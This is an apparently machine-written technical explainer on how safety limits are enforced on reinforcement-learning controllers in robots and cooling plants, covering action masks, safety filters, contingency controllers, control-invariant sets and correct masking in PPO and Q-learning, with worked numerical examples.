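# Action masks and contingency controllers: how safety limits are enforced on reinforcement learning in robots and power systems

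## How a learned controller is connected to a machine, and where its limits are enforced

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and measuring how well they turn out. After each action the program receives a number, higher for better results, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. Unlike an image classifier trained on pictures that people have labelled, it is not given the correct action for each situation. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to many systems, including robot arms, walking robots, cooling plants and power grids.

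When a controller learns by trial and error on physical equipment, some trials can cause damage. An arm can swing into a table, a plant's cooling water can get too warm, and a grid controller can overload a line. Engineers therefore limit the learned controller, or *agent*, with *safeguards*, which are mechanisms outside the agent's own decision rule that keep forbidden actions from reaching the machine. Safeguards differ mainly in where they sit between the agent and the motor.

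### One control step

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controls the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud takes a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would change future energy use, and the program picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy a set of safety constraints. It sends that choice to the site, where the local control system checks it against its own constraints, then carries it out through actuators, the devices (such as a valve motor or pump drive) that turn a command into a physical change. The next snapshot shows the result, and the energy used between snapshots can serve as the score.

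A robot goes through the same loop much faster and with an extra link, because the agent rarely commands the motors directly. Position control has become the dominant interface for learned manipulation, as Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, observe: the agent outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple local controller turns the target into a motor torque. The usual rule is

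$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

where $q$ is the measured joint angle, $\dot q$ its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed numbers called gains. The joint behaves as if a spring pulled it towards the target while a damper slowed it down. In *SERL* (2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, the agent sends a target ten times a second and the local controller runs a thousand times a second. One decision by the agent therefore governs a hundred steps of the local loop, and a bad target has a tenth of a second to do damage before the agent sends another.

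The local controller is a good place to enforce a limit. The *SERL* controller clips the target before a hard collision can happen. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates the force limit for a similar scheme. If the controller caps the distance between the target and the measured position at $\Delta$, the spring force is at most $k_p\Delta$. Between two ticks of a loop running at $f$ ticks per second, that distance can change by at most $2\Delta$, from $-\Delta$ to $+\Delta$, so the damper adds at most $2k_d\Delta f$. The combined force from the spring and damper is therefore at most $k_p\Delta + 2k_d\Delta f$, whatever the agent commands. Lowering the gains would also soften the contact, but the arm would then follow its targets less accurately.

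Another reason low gains are a poor safeguard is that an agent learns through the local controller and can learn to compensate for its settings. Bronars and colleagues trained an agent to hold a pose against random pushes while its local controller had soft gains. The arm still behaved stiffly, because the agent had learned to choose targets that counteracted the pushes. They also got the opposite result, an arm that yielded despite stiff gains. Low gains only make strong motion harder to command, whereas a hard cap holds whatever target the agent chooses.

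### The vocabulary

The *state* is the information that describes the machine at one moment. Strictly, it should include everything that affects what happens next, but real sensors seldom measure all of it. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) mentions motor wear and buildup in pipes, which matter but which no sensor measures. An *action* is what the agent sends out, such as a pump setting or a joint target. The *reward* is the number the agent gets back. For the pose-holding task, Bronars and colleagues used $1 - \tanh(\lVert q - g\rVert^2/\lambda)$, which equals 1 when the joints $q$ are exactly at the goal pose $g$ and falls towards 0 as they move away.

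Agents do not chase the next reward alone. They maximise the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes it as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a cooling agent can chill extra water now, for rewards of −3, −1 and −1 over three steps, or carry on as usual for −2, −2 and −2 (the numbers are invented). With $\gamma = 0.9$ the returns are −4.71 and −5.42, so chilling ahead wins although its first reward is worse. The same arithmetic can make a risky action attractive if the trouble comes late enough.

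A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and when there is a list of actions, it gives each action $a$ in state $s$ a probability, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A *value function* estimates return. $V(s)$ is the estimated return from following the policy from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. *Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best, because the estimates may be wrong. A simple version picks a random action a small fraction of the time. Exploring in a simulator does no harm, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that many real systems, including cooling plants, have no usable simulator, so the agent has to explore on the equipment itself.

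Actions are *discrete* when the agent picks from a list, such as how many pumps to run, and *continuous* when it outputs a number within a range, such as the target angle of an elbow joint. The difference matters for safeguards because software can check every item on a short list but not every number in a range.

*On-policy* methods learn from actions that the current policy has just chosen. For example, a walking robot updates its policy from its latest steps and then discards that data. *Off-policy* methods can learn from actions that another controller chose, so a cooling agent can train on logs from the plant's previous controller. When a safeguard changes a command, the machine carries out an action that the policy did not choose. Off-policy methods are designed to handle such data, but it violates the on-policy assumption that the current policy chose every action.

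### One forbidden command, four outcomes

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) bases its account of safeguards on a yes-or-no test, $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if action $a$ is verified as safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The actions that pass make up the *permitted set*. This set is normally smaller than the set of actions that would cause no violation, because a sound test may reject a harmless action but must never accept a harmful one. Engineers can compute the permitted set in several ways, such as simulating a model of the machine forward or working out a region of safe states in advance. We take the test as given for now.

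In a hypothetical plant with four pumps, the agent decides every five minutes how many to run. On a hot afternoon, its policy gives probability 0.4 to running one pump, 0.3 to two, 0.2 to three and 0.1 to four. Running only one would let the water overheat, so the test excludes that option.

An *action mask* is applied before the agent chooses an action. If choosing one pump is forbidden and the probabilities of the others sum to 0.6, the mask sets that pump's probability to zero and divides the others by 0.6 so that they add up to 1 again. The agent then draws from the remaining options, so it never generates the forbidden command.

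A *safety filter* acts after the agent has chosen an action but before the machine executes it. If the agent chooses "one pump", a filter that uses *projection* changes the command to the nearest permitted one, which is two pumps. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions. Pump counts have an obvious one, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that many discrete action sets have no sensible one. A filter that uses *replacement* substitutes a permitted action that need not resemble the original. Krasowski and colleagues found that the substitute is usually either drawn at random from the permitted set or given by a fixed failsafe rule, such as "run all four".

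All of these keep the single-pump command from the plant, yet they send it rather different commands on average:

| Safeguard | One pump | Two pumps | Three pumps | Four pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mask | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Replacement, random draw | 0 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Replacement, always four | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

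The mask preserves the relative weights the policy gives to the permitted actions. Projection moves each forbidden action to the edge of the permitted set, so the plant spends most of its time at settings that only just meet the limits, and the agent gathers most of its experience there.

Masks and filters are harder to tell apart when commands are continuous. There is no list of actions to remove options from, so Krasowski and colleagues build a mask that scales the agent's whole range to fit the permitted one. If a joint may normally move up to 10 degrees either way per step, but currently only 4, a request for 8 degrees becomes 3.2. Projection would have given 4. Scaling also reduces a harmless request for 2 degrees to 0.8, which projection would have left unchanged. *X-Safe* (2026), a safeguard for robot arms, is called "action masking" although it corrects an action that the policy has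 already proposed. It avoids projection to the boundary on the grounds that this often makes learning and deployment unstable. Readers may therefore need to check whether a "mask" acts before or after the policy proposes an action.

A *contingency controller* is a separate, usually simple controller outside the agent. A *monitor* decides when it takes over and when the agent gets control back. If the monitor checks commands, the single-pump command triggers a handover, and the plant's ordinary rules set the number of pumps from that step until the monitor returns control to the agent. If the monitor checks only the water temperature, the command goes through, one pump runs, and the water warms until it reaches a trigger temperature and the contingency controller takes over. The trigger should therefore be set some way below the real limit. Krasowski and colleagues count a failsafe controller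 as a form of replacement, which is accurate for a single step. But after a replacement the agent chooses again at the next step, whereas a takeover may last for hours.

Real installations combine these methods. Gasparik and colleagues describe how Google's cooling system drops actions in which it has low confidence, chooses from the rest, and checks the chosen action against constraints in the cloud and again on site. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the plant's conventional rules then take over. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also allow for a fallback "watchdog" controller, but argue that the learned policy should not explicitly rely on it.

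Grid operators use *contingency* differently, to mean the unplanned loss of a line, a transformer or a generator. In contingency analysis, they check whether the remaining equipment could carry the load after such a loss. This question arises whether or not any part of the grid has a learned controller.

### Penalties and budgets

The limit can also be built into the learning problem itself, with nothing between the agent and the machine. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward after every violation. Suppose running one pump earns 2 extra units of reward per step but overheats the water one time in a hundred, with a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 1 per step, less than the gain, so an agent that maximises return will keep running one pump and overheating the water. Bista makes the same point about a collision penalty of 100: the agent may still choose the collision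 if it expects more reward elsewhere. In the pump example, a penalty of 300 would make running one pump a net loss, but the agent would have to overheat the water a number of times to learn how large the risk is.

Constrained optimisation keeps reward and violations in separate accounts. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the standard form,

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^k(\pi) \le V_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

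where $R(\pi)$ is the cumulative reward of policy $\pi$, $C^k(\pi)$ is its cumulative cost under constraint $k$, and $V_k$ is the budget for that cost. This removes the guesswork about how many units of energy an overheating is worth. The budget usually applies to an expected total, however. A plant with a budget of one violation a day meets it by running cleanly for nine days and violating the limit ten times on the tenth.

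A common way to solve the problem is to penalize cost with a weight $\lambda$ that is adjusted during training. In Bista's notation, with measured cost $J_C$, budget $d$ and step size $\eta$, the update is $\lambda \leftarrow [\lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)]_+$, where the bracket keeps the weight from going below zero. The weight rises only when the measured cost is over budget, so a method of this kind needs violations to learn from unless its starting policy is already within budget. Such violations are acceptable in a simulator.

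Methods in which the agent learns the limits from experience remain popular because, as Krasowski and colleagues note, they need no explicit model of the machine, whereas a mask or filter with a hard guarantee needs a model that covers everything relevant to safety. Old logs don't help the agent learn the limits much, because Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect them to contain very few safety violations, since the previous controller presumably avoided them.

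Training with constraints also doesn't guarantee that the finished policy keeps to them on hardware. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints. They trained its policy with a method that randomly cuts training episodes short when the robot violates a constraint, so that violations reduce the agent's future reward. On the real robot, this policy alone still produced 10.04 violations per second. Adding a projection filter between the policy and the motors reduced this to 0.80. The same filter allowed no violations in simulation. Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the remaining violations on hardware to error in the filter's estimate of outside forces, which probably lags when a foot hits the ground. On a Kinova arm bolted to a fixed base, which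 has no foot impacts, the filter eliminated violations on hardware as well.

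## Turning an operating limit into a test of the next action

An operating limit usually sets a bound on a quantity. For example, the supply water must stay below 20 °C, or the elbow must not bend past 90 degrees. A safeguard has to turn that bound into a yes or no for each action the agent could take now. This is easy when the limit applies to the command itself and much harder when it applies to a later measurement.

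### Limits on commands and limits on measurements

A rule that pump speed must lie between 30% and 100% limits the command itself. Software can guarantee that the command complies by comparing the proposed speed with the two bounds, without any model of the pump. It can enforce a cap on how fast the speed command may change in the same way if it stores the previous command. It can also enforce a rule that a compressor must run for at least ten minutes after each start, if the state includes the time since the last start. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often add safety-relevant quantities to the state. These checks guarantee only that the command is within limits, not that the equipment will follow it, since a stuck valve stays shut whatever command it receives.

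Many important limits apply to measurements. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give temperatures, contact forces, battery levels and moving obstacles as examples. The agent affects these only indirectly, by setting a pump speed or a joint target, and the effect sometimes comes much later. The test therefore needs a model that predicts the measurement from the state and the action. Occasionally engineers can turn a measurement limit into a command limit, as with the cap on a robot arm's targets that bounds the force from its motors. Grid operators also apply limits to the measurements that would follow a hypothetical failure, because the N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component.

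A convenient first step is to write each limit as a margin, a number that is negative when the machine breaks the limit. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial, do this for a simulated car on a race track. The car must keep its speed $v$ between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second and its turn rate $\omega$ within $\pi/3$ radians per second. If $d$ is the distance to the edge of the track, the overall margin is

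$$l = \min\left(d,\; v - 0.1,\; 1.5 - v,\; \tfrac{\pi}{3} - |\omega|\right)$$

which goes negative as soon as the car breaks any one of the limits. The mixed units do no harm, since only the sign counts.

### Why checking the next position is not enough

A hypothetical joint must not pass 90 degrees. It is at 82 degrees and moving towards the limit at 60 degrees per second. The motor can slow it by at most 300 degrees per second squared, and the agent chooses a new command every 0.05 seconds.

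Suppose the agent proposes to hold the speed. By the next decision the joint will have moved 60 × 0.05 = 3 degrees, to 85, which is inside the limit, so a test of the next position alone passes the command. But stopping from speed $v$ with braking $a$ takes $v^2/2a$ degrees, here 60²/600 = 6, so even full braking from 85 ends at 91. The joint will cross the limit at about 24 degrees per second, and no later command can prevent it. Full braking would still pass the position test for the next two periods, taking the joint to 87.6 degrees and then to 89.5. From there, every available command leads past 90.

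If the agent instead proposes to slow evenly to 55 degrees per second, the joint travels 57.5 × 0.05 = 2.9 degrees, to 84.9. It then needs 55²/600 = 5.0 degrees to stop and ends near 89.9, just inside the limit, so the command is safe.

*Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control* (Zanolli and Del Prete, 2023) describes the position test's failure as a conflict between bounds. At 89.5 degrees and 30 degrees per second, staying below 90 degrees for one more period requires braking at 800 degrees per second squared, but the motor can supply only 300. The paper's simulation used a six-joint Baxter arm with a target half a radian beyond one joint's limit and a constant disturbance on every joint. When the controller tested only the next position and speed, that joint exceeded both its position and speed limits.

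The remedy is to test position and speed together, by asking whether the joint could still stop in time:

$$q + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le q_{\max} \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad v \le \sqrt{2a\,(q_{\max} - q)}$$

At 85 degrees the highest acceptable speed is 54.8 degrees per second, so a joint that arrives there at 60 fails the test. *Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration/Torque Control of Robot Manipulators* (Del Prete, 2018) derived the exact range of accelerations for which a joint can still stay within its limits afterwards. Earlier controllers used hand-tuned rules of thumb.

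### Control-invariant sets

The joint states that satisfy this inequality form a *control-invariant set* $C$, meaning that every state $s$ in $C$ has an available action $a$ for which the model predicts a next state $f(s,a)$ that is also in $C$. For the joint, full braking is such an action because it leaves the predicted stopping point unchanged. However, if the joint stops partway through a period, its deceleration continues until the period ends, so it backs up a little. By Zanolli and Del Prete's formula, this is harmless here as long as the joint's range is wider than 0.75 degrees and its speed limit is at least 15 degrees per second.

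*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) rightly distinguishes the states that respect the limits now from a smaller control-invariant set, but its formal definition of that set is too loose. It only requires that some action keep the next state within the limits. The joint at 85 degrees and 60 degrees per second meets that requirement, since full braking brings it to 87.6 degrees, but it will still hit the limit. The definition should require that some action keep the next state in the smaller set itself.

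Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, use the largest control-invariant set within the limits to define which actions are safe. An action is truly safe if every next state that could follow it lies in that largest set. A practical test usually verifies only some of these actions, which gives the nesting that Krasowski and colleagues write as

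$$\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_s(s) \subseteq \mathcal{A}$$

for the permitted set, the truly safe set and the set of all actions. In the example, the joint can do anything from speeding up at 300 degrees per second squared to braking at 300. The truly safe commands are those that brake at 92 or more. If engineers credit the motor with only 290, to leave a margin, the test demands braking of at least 108. It then rejects harmless commands between 92 and 108, and such margins can cost performance.

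The safety function $\varphi(s,a)$ can be defined using a control-invariant set $C$ in which every state satisfies the limits: $\varphi(s,a) = 1$ only if every next state that the model predicts lies in $C$. If the model predicts a range of next states because of disturbances, control invariance must mean that from each state in $C$, some action keeps the whole range inside $C$.

Krasowski and colleagues prove by induction that a machine that starts in $C$ can be kept safe. If the machine is in $C$ at step $t$, control invariance guarantees that at least one action passes the test. The safeguard has the machine execute an action that passes, and every such action leads to a state in $C$, so the machine is still in $C$ at step $t+1$. It therefore stays in $C$ and never breaks a limit. The proof does not depend on the policy, so it holds even for an untrained agent that picks commands at random.

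The proof covers only the moments when the agent decides. Zanolli and Del Prete point out that a joint can break a limit between two safe states, for instance by overshooting and coming back, so their method checks the whole period between decisions. The proof also does not apply to a machine already outside $C$, where the permitted set may be empty. In that case, their method commands full braking or full acceleration back towards the permitted range.

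### Ways to compute the test

A short formula gives the control-invariant set for a single joint, but most machines have no such formula. The methods available for those machines differ in what engineers must know and in how their computation scales.

| Method | What engineers must supply | Computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit set on a grid | Equations of motion and actuator limits | Exponential in the number of state variables beforehand, then a quick lookup | Impractical beyond about six variables |
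| Barrier function | Equations of motion and a suitable function | One inequality per decision | No general recipe for the function |
| Simulated backup | A simulator, a backup controller and a safe end state | One simulation per action checked | Rejects actions that only a different manoeuvre could rescue |
| Reachable sets | A model with bounds on each uncertainty, and a plan for later steps | Polynomial in the number of variables for common shapes | Prediction errors accumulate, so it rejects more |

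The grid method, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, finds the worst margin that the machine would meet if a perfect controller took over now. This value satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\, l(s),\; \max_{a} V(f(s,a)) \,\right\}$$

and the states with $V(s) \ge 0$ are the largest control-invariant set. Wang and colleagues' car has five state variables, and their grid has about 159 million points. A seven-joint arm has fourteen variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so even ten points per variable would make 10¹⁴. Joint limits avoid the problem, since engineers can treat each joint separately, but whether an arm hits itself depends on all of its joints at once.

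A *barrier function* $h$ describes the set by its sign, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. An action passes if $h(f(s,a)) \ge \beta(h(s))$, where $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0) = 0$, so the machine may approach the edge of the set but not cross it. For many machines, the continuous-time version of this condition is linear in the command, so a filter can quickly find the nearest permitted command.

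Finding $h$ is the hard part, and common constructions ignore how strong the actuators are. One of them limits the joint's speed to $\gamma$ times the remaining distance, where $\gamma$ is a constant the engineer picks. With $\gamma = 12$ per second, the rule allows 60 degrees per second at 85 degrees, which is too fast for the joint to stop in time. Following the rule from there would require braking at $\gamma v$ = 720 degrees per second squared. With $\gamma = 5$, the motor can brake hard enough to follow the rule, but the rule then requires 12 degrees of clearance at 60 degrees per second, twice the true stopping distance.

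Wang and colleagues measured the effect on their simulated car, using the grid solution as the reference. A barrier function of this kind classed many unsafe states as safe, with a false-safe rate of 25.51%. The car finished 68 of 100 runs without a collision using this function, compared with all 100 using the grid solution.

Simulating a backup controller avoids the search for a function. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three methods that do this. The simplest simulates one control period under the agent's control, then switches to a fixed backup controller. The action passes if the machine stays within its limits throughout and ends in a set of states where the backup can hold it indefinitely, such as standing still. Without the end condition, the check could pass an unsafe action. For example, after two periods of full braking from 85 degrees, a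 joint is at 89.5 degrees, within the limit but still moving. A simulation that stopped there would pass the action even though the joint is about to exceed its limit.

*Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021) uses this kind of check for robot arms. A background simulation covers the next interval and a braking trajectory to a stop. The arm brakes as quickly as its joint limits allow, which shortens the simulation.

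The drawback, as Kim and colleagues explain, is that the test depends on the backup manoeuvre rather than on what the agent would do. If the backup can only brake, the test rejects an action that leaves no room to stop, even if the agent could then have steered round the obstacle. One of the reviewed methods, *gatekeeper*, reduces the problem by searching for the latest moment at which the backup could still take over. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a predictive safety filter, which goes further by searching for any feasible backup trajectory but has to solve an optimisation problem at every decision.

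A single simulation follows one possible future, while a *reachable set* encloses all the futures that the stated uncertainties allow, using a simple shape such as a box. Suppose the joint's position is known to within 0.1 degrees and its speed to within 1 degree per second, and its braking lies between 290 and 300. Slowing by 5 degrees per second could then lead to a stopping point anywhere from 89.6 to 90.4 degrees, so the test rejects a command that the simple calculation passed. The set must include every real outcome, but it usually includes some impossible ones too, and this excess can build up over a long prediction.

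Neural networks can approximate these sets for machines with many variables, but the test is then no longer sound by construction. In *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated braking from 3 million states of a seven-joint arm and labelled each state by whether the arm hit itself before stopping. A network trained on these labels correctly classified 99.27% of all test states and 99.74% of the safe ones, which implies that it passed unsafe states in at least 0.47% of the tests. That may be good enough for a careful experiment, but the induction proof holds only if the network never passes an unsafe state.

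Sampling can at least bound such errors. For a racing car with seven state variables, Wang and colleagues simulated two seconds of driving from each of a million starts and shrank the learned sets until they were nearly certain that the unsafe fraction was at most 1%. This statistical bound is useful, but it applies to two-second runs in a simulator and doesn't rule out a failure on any particular run.

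### What a guarantee assumes

The induction proof is about the model. It holds for the machine only if the model's predictions include every real next state. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model *conformant*. It can be much simpler than the machine, as long as it keeps everything that affects safety.

One wrong number can break the guarantee. In the braking example, slowing to 55 degrees per second left less than a tenth of a degree to spare. If the motor can brake at only 290 degrees per second squared rather than 300, the joint stops at 90.1 degrees, past its limit, even though the test allowed the command and the safeguard worked as designed.

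Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *VRA* that hard braking at high speed uses up the voltage available to an electric motor, so its braking is weakest when the joint is moving fastest. They enforced joint limits on a wheel-legged quadruped with Del Prete's method, which assumes constant maximum braking. With planning steps of 0.05 seconds, the robot became unstable and failed a two-legged jump. When braking limits were recalculated from the available voltage, it completed the jump within its joint limits. With constant braking limits and shorter planning steps, the robot completed the jump with some oscillation, but still failed a task that combined standing on two legs with arm movements.

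Engineers can allow for errors of this sort by treating them as a bounded disturbance. Zanolli and Del Prete subtract the largest possible disturbance from the available braking. If a disturbance could reduce the joint's braking from 300 to 200 degrees per second squared, stopping from 60 degrees per second would take 9 degrees instead of 6, and the joint at 82 degrees would already be outside the safe set. In their simulations, with disturbances of up to a third of the maximum acceleration, joints crossed their limits when the method ignored the disturbance but not when it allowed for it.

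The same scheme covers bounded sensor errors, but not a sensor that sticks at its last reading, because its error has no such bound. For a simple position controller, Zanolli and Del Prete convert position and speed errors of at most $\bar w_q$ and $\bar w_v$ into a disturbance of at most $k_p \bar w_q + k_d \bar w_v$, where $k_p$ and $k_d$ are the controller's gains. With the gains from their Baxter simulation, about 1000 and 63, errors of 0.001 radians and 0.01 radians per second count as a disturbance of 1.6 radians per second squared.

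People's movements are also hard to bound, since someone can walk into an arm that has already stopped. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often settle for a weaker requirement, under which unavoidable violations caused by others do not count against the machine. A correct bound can also become wrong over time. Oh and colleagues assume that the machine's behaviour does not change, but it does change when a brake wears.

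The test covers only the limits that someone has written down. The barrier function in Wang and colleagues' comparison covered the edge of the track but not the limits on speed and turn rate, and they give this as a reason for its failures. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that operators of real systems often take safety limits for granted and never specify them. A safeguard also enforces a badly set limit as strictly as a good one, which can matter a great deal in a live cooling plant.

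## Masking a list of choices

The mask in the earlier pump example changed the agent's probabilities directly. Most software gets the same result by changing the raw scores used to compute them, which takes a few lines of code. Mistakes usually come later, when the learning algorithm has to apply the same mask again.

### From scores to a choice

A policy network for a list of actions ends in one number per action, called a score or *logit*, which may be positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the scores $l_i$ into probabilities:

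$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, wrote out the masking procedure, which developers of game-playing systems had already used with little explanation. It runs as follows:

1. The safeguard tests every action in the current state and produces a list of ones and zeros.
2. The software replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, typically $-10^8$.
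3. The softmax turns the altered scores into probabilities. The exponential of $-10^8$ is too small for a computer to represent, so a forbidden action gets probability zero.
4. The agent draws an action from these probabilities, and the software stores the state, the action and the mask.
5. After a batch of steps, the learning algorithm recomputes the probabilities with the stored masks and adjusts the network.

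In Huang and Ontañón's example, four actions have the same score of 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. If the third is forbidden, the probability of each remaining action rises to 0.33.

The last step depends on how the log-probability of the chosen action $a_j$ changes with each score $l_i$. For a softmax, this derivative is $1 - \pi(a_i \mid s)$ if $i = j$ and $-\pi(a_i \mid s)$ otherwise. Suppose the agent picks the first action and gets a return of 1. Without a mask, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which raises the first score and lowers the other three. With the mask, it is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The third entry is zero because the software replaced the network's third score with a constant, so that score no longer affects the action probabilities.

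The zero applies only to that action in that state. A network uses the same weights in every state, so an update from a cool morning, when one pump is enough, can still change the score for running one pump on a hot afternoon.

### Why this is the correct gradient

It may seem that an outside rule which overrides the network would spoil the mathematics of learning. Policy-gradient methods rely on a theorem about any policy whose probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters $\theta$. If the agent draws its actions from that policy, then the average of

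$$G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

points in the direction that increases expected return. Huang and Ontañón showed that the masked policy $\pi'_\theta$ meets the condition. In any given state, the mask either passes a score through unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The update is therefore the true policy gradient of $\pi'_\theta$, provided the software uses $\pi'_\theta$ both to draw the action and to compute the logarithm.

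The result covers the masked policy, which controls the machine. It does not guarantee that the network's unmasked probabilities are sensible.

A simple way to check an implementation is to give every action the same return. The agent then has nothing to learn, so the updates should average to zero. In the masked example, the first score changes by 0.67 when the agent picks the first action and by −0.33 when it picks either of the other two permitted actions. These changes cancel, apart from rounding.

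### Sampling with the mask and updating without it

A common bug is to draw the action from the masked probabilities but compute the update from the unmasked ones, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. It fails the check above because the three possible updates now average (0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083), so the software lowers the score of the forbidden action, which the agent has never tried. If the returns are negative, as they are when the reward is minus the energy used, that score goes up instead. Most implementations first subtract an estimate of the average return, which removes much of this bias.

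A related problem arises in *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the algorithm Huang and Ontañón used, and subtracting an average doesn't fix it. PPO keeps each update small by comparing an action's new probability with its probability when the agent chose it. Before any learning, the ratio of new to old probability should be 1. If the software stored the masked probability of 0.33 and now computes the unmasked 0.25, the ratio starts at 0.75. With two permitted actions out of 576 and equal scores, it starts at 1/288.

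In Huang and Ontañón's experiments, successive policies differed far more with naive masking than with any other method they tried. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The problem was much less visible in the agents' scores, as the results below show, so logging the divergence as well as the return is useful.

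Standard software can prevent the bug. Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, includes a version of PPO that gets the mask from a function the user attaches to the environment and reuses that mask during learning. Its documentation warns that this version behaves like ordinary PPO unless the user has wrapped the environment to supply masks, so one missing line of code can leave the agent without a mask.

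### Masked Q-learning

Q-learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action instead of assigning probabilities, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. With a mask, it takes the highest-valued permitted action and explores by drawing at random from the permitted set. This keeps forbidden actions from reaching the machine, but the agent may still learn the wrong values.

The trouble is in the update. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target that includes the best value available from $s'$. The masked target is

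$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_\varphi(s')} Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s')$ is the permitted set in the *next* state. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions, so it credits the agent with rewards that the mask will later stop it from collecting.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small decision tree. The upper branch leads to a fork between an unsafe path worth 3 and a safe path worth 1. The lower branch is safe and worth 2. An agent that learns without a mask values the upper branch at 3 and takes it. If engineers then mask its choices, it stays safe but still takes the upper branch, where the path worth 3 is now blocked, and gets 1. An agent with the mask in its update values the upper branch at 1, so it takes the lower branch and gets 2, twice the return of the agent whose mask applies only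 to its choices.

An unmasked maximum causes a second problem when the agent trains under the mask from the start. The agent never takes a forbidden action, so no experience corrects the network's estimate of that action's value. If the estimate is too high, it can become the maximum, and the error then spreads to the value estimates for earlier states.

Kalweit and colleagues also tested trees with more unsafe branches. Compared with Q-learning under a prohibitive penalty for unsafe states, the masked update needed 25% fewer samples to find the best safe path with one distracting branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten.

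The software must store the next state's mask with each transition or recompute it from the stored state. An engineer who trains a cooling agent on old plant logs must recompute the mask, which is possible only if the logs contain every quantity used in the safety test. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) describes a simple implementation that sets the values of infeasible actions to minus infinity both when the agent chooses an action and when the software computes the training loss.

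### The 2020 game experiment

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent earned a point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker returned it to base. A game lasted at most 200 steps. Each action had eight parts, including the map square of the unit to command, what the unit should do and in which direction. On a 24×24 map, this gave about 3 billion combinations. Usually only two of the 576 squares held a unit that the agent could command, so a square picked at random held one about 0.35% of the time.

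The experiments used PPO to train agents for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, with four random seeds per setting. Some agents had a correct mask and others a naive one. A third group had no mask but received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The last test removed the mask from agents that had trained with a correct one. The table gives the average return over the last ten games. For the penalty group, it shows only the best of the four penalties on each map.

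| Method | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mask | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Naive mask | 59.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Best penalty | 40.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mask removed after training | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

Correctly masked agents got their first reward within the first 0.08% of training time on every map. The penalties worked only on the smallest map. On the largest, agents with a penalty of 0.1 learned to avoid invalid units almost completely before they found useful actions, and they averaged only 0.25 points. With no penalty, agents on that map picked an invalid unit in about 198 of the 200 steps.

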